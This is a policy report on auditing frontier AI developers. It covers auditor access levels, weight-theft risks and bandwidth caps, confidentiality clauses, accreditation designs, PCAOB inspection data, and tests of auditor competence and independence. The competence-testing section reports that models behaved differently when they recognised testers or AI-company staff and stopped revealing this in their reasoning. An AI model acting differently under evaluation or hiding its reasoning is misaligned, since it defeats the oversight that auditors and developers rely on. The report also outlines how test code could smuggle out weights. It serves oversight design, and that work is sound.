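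Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this "de facto white-box" access. They list the testing techniques each kind of access allows, and this kind allows every one that full white-box access does. The auditor loses only the ability to copy the model's parameters. An auditor who insists on taking a copy should therefore have to name a test that requires one.

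A stricter version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. It can hide the weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems that no customer used, so a developer could not yet rely on the method for a full frontier model.

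Sealed systems are expensive to build, and they slow the work down because a person or program has to check each result before it leaves. Attackers may also be able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Even with unlimited tests on a model, an auditor would learn little about how the company trained it, who approved its release or what other models exist, and would have to return to the reading room to answer those questions.

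### The access each assurance level needs

How much access an audit needs depends on how confident its readers want to be in the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each with a list of the access required.

| Level | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, with the model's reasoning visible and some safety filters switched off | A few internal documents, written statements and interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
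| AAL-2 | Partial access to the insides of key systems, with all safeguards removable | Full safety arguments, decision records, samples of training logs, past incidents and wider interviews | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data and detailed records of computing use | Any process, decision or relevant member of staff, and internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
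| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, with the ability to inspect weights, data and hardware | Several independent teams and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin soon. An AAL-1 auditor could report that it found no sign in three weeks of queries that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

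Remote queries and a few documents are enough for AAL-1. AAL-2 would normally require a reading room and a sealed system as well. The embedded assessments at OpenAI include some AAL-2 material, such as the company's full safety arguments, but Transluce's six weeks there are shorter than the months AAL-2 requires. No level requires an auditor to take away a copy of the weights, and even AAL-4 requires only the ability to inspect them.

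At higher assurance levels, readers rely less on the company's word, but a bad auditor could learn more. At AAL-3, the lead auditor would follow the company's major decisions for several years and would inevitably learn its methods. A sealed system can't erase that knowledge, so background and ownership checks matter more as the level rises.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues offer a matrix that matches eight kinds of access with seven risks, plus the use of a model as a weapon. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. The matrix also gives each kind of access a level, with AL1 for black-box, AL3 for white-box and AL2 for anything between.

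A "high" rating means the access is a main way of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the five risks most relevant to taking material away or interfering with a model. A dash means the matrix has no rating.

| Access | Level | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from its methods | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
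|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | AL1–2 | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | AL2–3 | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | AL2–3 | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Settings, such as hidden instructions | AL1–2 | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | AL2–3 | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| Test data and results | AL1–2 | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
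| Connected tools and systems | AL1–2 | – | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–3 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. Auditors need it for fine-tuning, but the developer can limit the danger by letting them change a temporary copy inside the sealed system and deleting that copy afterwards. An easier precaution, based on the column on lasting access, is to make every auditor's account expire automatically.

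The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "indicative". Google, whose models outsiders would be testing, supported the project, though the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. A blank cell in the matrix can still carry risk. Training data has no rating for access that continues after the audit, but a former auditor who could still open the data store would plainly be a danger. The matrix also has no row for staff interviews, board papers or security plans, which make up much of the evidence in a review of safety practices.

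The labels also do not match the assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as black-box but include the model's reasoning and the probabilities behind its word choices. Hurel and colleagues place those probabilities and the raw reasoning at AL2. A contract should list each item the auditor will get, because two honest parties could agree to "black-box access" and mean different things.

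### How long it takes to copy a model

A sealed system has to send out results, and malicious test code could hide pieces of the model's weights in them. Capping the speed of outgoing data slows this kind of theft. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

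| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A collection of source code | 50 megabytes | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| A 100-page report in plain text | 0.3 megabytes | Almost instant | 2 seconds |

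In a six-week audit, a thief using the slower connection without a break could remove 45 percent of the uncompressed weights, or 91 percent of the compressed version. Many audits are shorter than the 93 days needed to take all the uncompressed weights, but an assessment as long as Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would leave enough time. Ten separate connections, each capped at 1 megabit a second, would cut the 93 days to about nine.

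A limit on the total amount of data is therefore better than a speed limit alone. If only 10 gigabytes may leave during the audit, a thief can get at most 1 percent of the one-terabyte model, however long the audit lasts. The limit works best when every other route out is closed. Anthropic reports that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so it would have to make an exception for an auditor's results.

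Neither kind of cap does much to protect anything smaller than a model. The report in the table could describe a valuable training method, and it would take two seconds to send. An auditor can remember a finding such as "the monitoring does not cover this group of models" and take it away without using a connection. A cap designed for weights also barely restricts distillation. A connection of 1 megabit a second can carry 10.8 gigabytes a day, enough for billions of words of the model's answers if the developer doesn't limit queries.

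### When the company under audit sets the limits

Developers set most of these restrictions themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that outside evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess, which generally determine the testing conditions.

From 2028, Illinois law will require a large developer to give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the law also lets the developer restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material, and require the auditor to read everything on the premises. The developer may do this to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, grounds that cover nearly everything an auditor would want to see.

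There is a good case for the clause, since the developer would bear much of the loss from a leak and knows which files are most dangerous. Thieves cannot steal files from an audit firm that has not kept any. Strict handling rules may also lead to deeper audits, because Hurel and colleagues find that security worries are one reason developers restrict access.

But the clause also lets a company decide how its auditor may record evidence against it. Suppose an auditor reads an incident log on Monday and hears a manager describe the same incident differently on Thursday. Without notes, the auditor may not notice the difference and can't prove it. If a dispute begins a year later, the company will hold the only copy of the log. Outsiders would struggle to tell when the company was using security as a pretext, because much of the material really is sensitive.

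The law seems to assume that auditors will have notes. The auditing standards it refers to normally call for working papers that another auditor could follow, and the law exempts an auditor's notes and working papers from public records requests if they reach the state. But a developer could prevent auditors from having any notes by banning them.

An auditor that objects has few options, because the audit section of the law contains no appeal procedure and the auditor cannot enforce the law itself. Its best leverage is refusing to sign the report, which the lead auditor must certify. A refusal could leave the developer without its required audit, but the developer could then look for a more compliant firm.

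A custodian independent of both the auditor and the developer would solve the problem of missing evidence. It would keep the auditor's notes and selected documents sealed until the auditor, a reviewer or a regulator had good reason to open them. But this would give thieves one more place to attack. A simpler version might be enough for most material. The notes would stay in a locked store on the developer's premises, and the auditor would leave with a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody could rebuild a long document from the code, but it would show later whether anyone had altered the file.

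Publishing the restrictions would take even less effort. An Illinois audit report must describe the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, but the law does not expressly require it to list what the developer forbade or refused. Every report could include that list without revealing a secret. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to treat a company's refusal of access without adequate justification as a sign that the evidence was unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). They compare this with accounting standards, under which auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

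When people disagree in good faith about security, someone needs to settle the dispute quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation so that disputes do not stall the audit. A regulator would have more power than a mediator. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists as one option a government agency that could act when an evaluator lacked the time or access for a sound evaluation. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. To guard against overreach, the proposal suggests that the agency might have to go to court first.

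### Anthropic's rule on secrets and criticism

The same proposal would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters, or a model's architecture, cost or size. Developers should generally not restrict anything else evaluators publish, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. Evaluators would read the full risk report and say publicly whether the passages removed from the public version were important and whether the developer had good reason to remove them.

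This rule would stop a developer from using a confidentiality agreement to silence criticism, and readers would at least learn that a blacked-out passage mattered. But they would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence, and an evaluator that had kept nothing would find it hard to defend a finding the developer disputed. The rule would work better with sealed notes or a custodian. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it is one of the companies the evaluators would examine.

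The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, forbids reviewers to disclose confidential information but does not mention copying or keeping it. Reviewers receive the risk report with only the cuts that the law or the company's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also state whether any of their disagreements with the company depend on a passage hidden from the public. The policy guarantees this review only when a report both covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request a review at other times.

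Contracts signed this winter could fairly forbid auditors to remove sensitive files, provided they let auditors take notes, store those notes where the developer cannot read or alter them, and publish a list of every restriction. These terms would not harm a developer with a genuine security concern.

### What Firm A could still do

Firm A, the imaginary 40-person audit firm, might fail any of three checks. Each failure calls for different limits.

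| Failed check | Access Firm A could have | What the developer should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Security: nobody independent has examined its cloud account | Logged queries from the developer's own devices, and risk reports in a supervised room | Anything Firm A would store on its own systems or in its cloud account |
| Ownership: it cannot show who controls the fund's 18 percent of the votes | Logged queries to a model with its safeguards on, and tests that the developer runs | Training methods, lists of unrepaired flaws, models without safeguards, and all access to the model's internals |
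| Staff: one of the 12 people who see audit material does not pass | The planned access for the other 11 | Everything, from that one person |

The security failure harms the audit least. If Firm A's weakness is its cloud account, the developer can keep all the material in its own building, and Firm A could still carry out an AAL-1 audit.

A failure on ownership is more serious, because a supervised room does not stop a shareholder from asking Firm A's managers what their staff read there. With the access in the table, Firm A could not meet even AAL-1, which requires access to some internal documents and the ability to switch off safety filters. The developer could use the results as extra testing but should not present them as an independent audit. A second firm should score the same test results, because an owner could still influence Firm A's conclusions.

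If one employee fails the check, Firm A can usually replace that person and carry on. If nobody else at Firm A has the same skills, the developer should hire another firm for that part of the work rather than relax the check.

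## Choosing an accrediting body and removing bad auditors

When a developer vets Firm A and restricts what it can see, the next developer to consider the firm must repeat that vetting. An accrediting body could check each audit firm once for all its clients, monitor it afterwards and withdraw its accreditation if its work or security failed. Nobody has set up such a body for frontier audits, and those who want one disagree about who should run it.

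### Four designs and their supporters

The accrediting body could be a government agency that licenses auditors, a private board under government supervision, or an accreditor that applies ISO standards. Governments could also do the most sensitive audits themselves. The ratings below are judgements based on how similar schemes have worked.

| Design | Expertise | Intelligence about foreign ties | Independence from industry | Independence from politics | Speed | Cost |
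|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government licence | Limited by government pay | Good | Good, apart from lobbying | Weak | Slow; the Pentagon's CMMC scheme took five years | Moderate |
| Supervised private board | Better, as it can pay more | None, unless a law provides it | Depends on its funding and members | Partial | Needs a law, then perhaps a year or two | Moderate |
| ISO accreditation | Strong on procedure, weak on frontier models | None | Partial; the firms it approves pay its fees | Strong | Fast once a suitable standard exists | Low |
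| Public bodies as auditors | Depends on keeping skilled testers | Good | Good | Weak | Fast for a few models | High |

Foreign ties are easiest to check when a government agency licenses auditors, because the agency can ask the intelligence services about a firm's owners and staff. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), wants governments to set safety goals and license several private IVOs, which would compete to find the best ways to check whether developers meet those goals. Competition might improve the tests, but if developers choose and pay their IVO, the IVOs could also compete by being easy to satisfy, especially if a pass brings legal protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified firms would leave almost everyone worse off.

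The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives a related warning that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, and could miss the most serious risks or the harms that affect people most. The Center's example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accreditor could approve excellent auditors and still achieve little if the law requires them to assess the wrong things.

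Brundage and colleagues favour a private "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the nonprofit that inspects US auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new body would accredit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. It would also write standards, which the government would approve. It could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, Brundage and colleagues would give it several sources of money, let several governments appoint and remove board members, and reserve many board seats for people from outside AI and auditing. An international board would probably find it harder to get intelligence about foreign ties, since governments rarely share files on named people with private organisations.

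The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, most of it from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. It oversees the auditors of thousands of companies, so a board for frontier AI could start much smaller.

ISO accreditation needs no new law, and accreditors already know how to check whether an auditor keeps proper records and manages conflicts of interest. But they lack a standard for frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It mainly covers independence, access and disclosure, so an accreditor would still need a way to judge whether a firm can find a dangerous ability in a model.

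*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument for public auditors by comparing nine audit regimes, most of them American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, finance and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking a company's claims was expensive, and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help to design the checks, gather evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them.

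Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms would run black-box tests and audit governance and security under public supervision. The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the arrangement works. Stein and colleagues assign security audits to private firms because other industries have long done so, even though a security auditor at a frontier developer may hold a list of unfixed flaws.

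### What PCAOB inspections have found

The PCAOB offers the best evidence on whether supervising auditors works, because it has published inspection results for two decades. It records a serious deficiency when a firm signed its opinion without enough supporting evidence. In 2025 its staff inspected 143 firms, examined parts of 780 audits, and found serious deficiencies in 23 percent of those audits (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

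| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| The "Big Four" US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | – | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | – | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | – | 24% | 26% |
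| Other foreign firms | – | 76% | 58% |

The 2023 figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), which also gives a longer record for the Big Four. Their combined rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021. It more than doubled in two years before it fell, so audit quality got worse even after two decades of inspections.

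These rates do not measure how many company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB (2026) faulted three of 64 audits in its report on Deloitte, but notes there that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially misstated. Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky. The deficiency rate for all audits is therefore probably lower.

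Even so, the inspections found a lot of poor work by respected firms. At BDO, one of the six largest firms, inspectors faulted 25 of 29 audits in 2023 and 10 of 29 two years later. Clients and investors could hardly have detected these problems themselves, and buyers of AI audits face the same difficulty.

It is less clear that the inspections caused the improvement. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, suspects that the inspectors or their superiors became more lenient. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14 and 17 percent, rather than the actual 8. EY's own rate fell from 28 percent to 5, and he puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

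Kramer is suspicious because the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members since President Trump returned to office, and has cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. An audit firm sees its inspection report in draft and has 30 days to ask the board for changes. It can then ask the SEC to review the findings before publication. This process is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any findings were dropped, and Kramer admits to speculating.

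The rate at the other US firms with more than 100 clients also fell, by 34 percentage points. General leniency or a general improvement would explain that better than the board favouring only the biggest and most influential firms, in which case the smaller ones should not have improved as much. Regulators elsewhere did not see the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

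The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions in 2025 (37, down from 51 the year before), and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It finished most of those cases before its chair was forced out in July.

An AI accreditor would have to examine nearly every audit, rather than a sample as the PCAOB does. PCAOB inspectors sampled 64 audits at each Big Four firm, enough to calculate a meaningful percentage, but a frontier AI auditor may complete only two or three audits a year. Examining nearly all of them would be manageable at first, because there would be few audits with only six developers.

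### Political control of the accreditor

The government options look weaker after this year's events at the US government's own AI testing centre. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, based on accounts from two unnamed former officials.

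Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might change or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Nobody has reported that the White House changed a test result, and the accounts of the new reporting lines come from anonymous sources.

The centre's other problems are better established and would matter just as much if it accredited auditors. It hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for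 AI audits. At an assumed $250,000 each, 200 employees would cost $50 million a year, five times the centre's budget.

Auditors could be especially vulnerable to a political licensing office. An auditor that criticised a company close to the administration might lose its licence, and other auditors might then hold back their own criticism. The FRONTIER Act would put its licensing official in the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISSI.

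Kramer's account shows that a private board is vulnerable too, since the SEC could replace nearly all of the PCAOB's members. But the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a listed company's auditor, so Kramer could see the sudden drop and question it. Outsiders have nothing to question at CAISSI because it has stayed silent. A law that creates an AI accreditor should therefore require it to publish every decision and report how many findings it changed after the draft stage. The law should also give the accreditor's leaders fixed terms and protect them from dismissal without cause.

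An AI scheme could divide the work among three bodies, much as CMMC already splits the approval of assessors between the Pentagon and a private body. A supervised private board would judge competence and independence. A security agency would tell the board only whether it objected to a firm's owners or staff, and the firm could appeal to a judge with access to secret evidence. A public testing body would repeat a few of the most dangerous tests. A politically directed agency could still block a good firm, but it could not approve a bad one or rewrite an audit. This looks like the best available arrangement, though it needs a new law and close cooperation between the three bodies.

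### Testing competence

An accreditor can test an auditor's skill most directly with a trial audit in which it has planted the faults. It could set up an imaginary developer with an openly available model, a safety report, logs and staff who answer questions. Applicants would look for faults such as these:

- a harmful ability that appears only after a little extra training
- a group of models that the monitoring does not cover
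- a safety report whose figures do not match the logs
- an incident that is missing from the index
- a model that behaves better when it recognises a tester

The last fault is based on a real problem. Krywko reports that Transluce found models changing their behaviour based on the user's inferred identity, and giving more cautious answers to staff of AI companies. Newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have identified the user.

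The accreditor should also test applicants on sound controls that look suspicious, and mark them down for reporting these as faults. Otherwise a firm could pass by criticising everything. The accreditor should grade the applicant's report too, because an auditor that missed a fault but said clearly which systems it had not examined is safer than one that claimed to have checked them all.

The number of planted faults matters a lot. Suppose a good firm finds each fault 80 percent of the time, a weak firm finds it 50 percent of the time, and finding one fault does not help a firm find the next.

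| Trial | Good firm passes | Weak firm passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faults, 7 needed to pass | 88% | 17% |
| 20 faults, 14 needed to pass | 91% | 6% |

In a trial with ten faults, about one weak firm in six would pass and one good firm in eight would fail. Doubling the number of faults would catch most of the weak firms that pass, but would make the trial longer and more expensive. The accreditor would also have to write new faults regularly and keep them secret, because a firm under pressure to pass may cheat, as KPMG did when it used stolen inspection plans.

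A trial cannot show how a firm behaves when a paying client wants good news, so the accreditor also needs to review real work. Its inspectors could check whether the working papers support the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access and the accreditor compares the results. Repeating two deeper audits a year would cost at least $2 million, based on their rough estimate for one. Each repeat would also give a second firm access to the developer's secrets, which is a reason to repeat only the most important parts of an audit.

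A firm's credentials should state which kinds of audit it is qualified to do. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit method and ethics, with endorsements for specialties such as capability testing, information security and biosecurity. A firm could then be allowed to review a developer's safety practices but not to test whether its model can help someone develop biological weapons.

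### Testing independence

Fees are the hardest part of an independence test because there are so few clients. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit firm usually becomes too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of its yearly fees. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 16.7 percent of its fees from each. It would need seven equal clients to fall below 15 percent and eleven to fall below 10 percent.

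A strict limit would therefore favour big consultancies with other business, or firms that audit every developer, which makes them a target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and so likely to depend on the companies they assess.

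It would be better for the accreditor to assign auditors to developers and pay them from a common fund that developers pay into. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence for this from outside AI. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, while others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. A developer might reasonably object to an auditor it does not trust with its secrets, so it could be allowed to reject one or two names if it gives written reasons.

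Earlier consulting is easier to deal with. The accreditor can ask for a list of everything the firm has sold to the developer, bar the firm from auditing its own advice, and copy ISO's two-year wait for individual consultants.

Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer and own shares in it, and a private company's shares can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the auditee and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period for the developer's former employees excluded too many specialists, those who left recently could do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. The accreditor should check who did the work as well as who signed the report, because a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor with closer ties to the developer.

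Auditors moving to jobs at developers may be a bigger danger, since an auditor who hopes to be hired by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The accreditor could require firms to report every job offer from an auditee and take the person off the audit at once. A ban on joining the developer for a year after the audit would be stronger, though some specialists might refuse to become auditors.

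Auditors who work inside a developer for months can also lose their independence even when no money is involved. Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that these auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Audit firms could rotate their embedded staff and have someone who has never worked on the site review the findings.

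### After approval

A credential reflects a firm as it was when the accreditor examined it, and any later change of owner, staff or systems could make the credential inaccurate. The Pentagon and the FCC set deadlines for reporting new foreign interests or owners, but those deadlines start only once the change has happened. An AI auditor should instead report a planned sale before it closes, so that the accreditor can remove sensitive material before the new owner takes over.

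The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others at least once every three years. Three years is too long for frontier AI, so the accreditor should inspect every firm with a frontier client each year. At least one visit should be unannounced, because a firm with a week's notice can tidy its access records. Inspectors could check the firm's record of who opened a particular file against the developer's own logs. A firm that suspects a breach should tell the accreditor when it tells the client, so the accreditor can warn the firm's other clients if they are at risk.

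An accreditor needs milder punishments than withdrawing a credential, which it might hesitate to do when only a handful of firms are qualified. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. In September, it added such criticisms to two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). A year would often be too long for an AI auditor, because its weaknesses might expose an unreleased model, so the deadlines below are shorter.

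| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Poor records or a late report of a minor change | A private warning, published if the firm has not fixed the problem in 90 days |
| Weak work in one specialty | Loss of that endorsement until the firm passes a new trial |
| Suspected breach, or a new owner who has not passed the checks | Immediate suspension of access to sensitive material, with a hearing within two weeks |
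| Hidden ownership, invented evidence or sale of a client's secrets | Withdrawal, publication of the reasons and referral to prosecutors |

An accreditor can suspend an auditor before a hearing, because stolen secrets cannot be recovered, but it should hold a hearing before withdrawing accreditation, because withdrawal may destroy the firm. A developer might file a complaint to get rid of an auditor whose finding it dislikes, so the accreditor should ask for evidence before it acts and let the audit continue where that is safe. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, so that a company cannot sue them over an honest report that lowers its share price.

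When a firm loses its credential, the audits it has already signed should not all become void. Its findings may still be sound if the reason was a break-in to its network, but none of its recent findings can be trusted if it took money for a lenient report. The accreditor could mark each report "under review" on a public list, have another firm check the working papers, and then confirm or cancel the report. Developers that need an audit by law would also need time to replace a cancelled one. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, the SEC let its clients file unaudited accounts first if they could not get audited ones in time.

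Securing the data a suspended firm holds is more urgent than dealing with its reports. On the day of the suspension, developers should cancel the firm's keys and accounts and collect any devices they lent it. The firm should not delete its files immediately, because they may contain the evidence against it. It should hand its working papers to the accreditor or another custodian, who would keep them sealed for the review. The firm would then delete its own copies, have an outside examiner confirm the deletion, and get the same confirmation from its subcontractors. Its staff must remain bound by confidentiality after the firm loses its credential, and even if it closes.

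### Too few firms to be strict

The main objection to strict accreditation is that almost no auditors would qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic have named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture for their latest outside assessments. Irregular and Redwood Research have also done recent work for these companies, which brings the total to eight. Other firms surely have some of the skills, but eight is a fair estimate of how many have recently done such work at the two companies. None of the eight is known to cover all four kinds of audit to a high standard.

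The wider market does not help much. At least ten certification bodies are accredited for AI management systems, but none has had to show that it can examine a frontier model. DSIT, the British technology department, lists quality and skills among the main problems of the UK market, which has at least 524 companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current practice as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

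Audits would need fewer people than the objection implies. Apollo had six people at OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months of work. If each of the four kinds of audit took that much work, and each of the six developers had all four once a year, the total would be 576 person-months a year, or 48 people working full time (24 × 4 × 6 ÷ 12). Finding the right mix of people is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand.

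Provisional approval would let new firms start while limiting the harm they could do. Brundage and colleagues already suggest that people without accreditation could take part in audits in limited roles, and they see university researchers as a large source of new auditors. The accreditor could extend the idea to whole firms on these terms:

- The firm has passed the trial audit in at least one specialty, and the ownership and staff checks.
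- It works under an accredited lead auditor, who signs the report.
- It sends logged queries and reads documents in a supervised room, but keeps no sensitive files.
- The accreditor reviews all its work.
- Its reports say on the first page that its approval is provisional.
- The approval ends after 18 months unless the firm has earned a full one.

The expiry date matters because an accreditor short of firms will want to keep extending provisional approvals. There is similar pressure to extend CMMC's 27-month deadline for full accreditation. The terms of provisional approval would also limit what the audits can prove. Some work, such as tests on a model's internals, would have to wait for a fully accredited firm or a public body. Waiting a few months is better than giving such access to a firm nobody has checked.

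Firm A could use this route if it passed a trial in model testing and settled the question of its Chinese-backed fund. Its cloud account would matter less at first, because it would keep no sensitive files there. But the firm should not get even provisional approval while nobody knows who controls the fund's votes, because supervised work would help it build a record but would not show who owns it.
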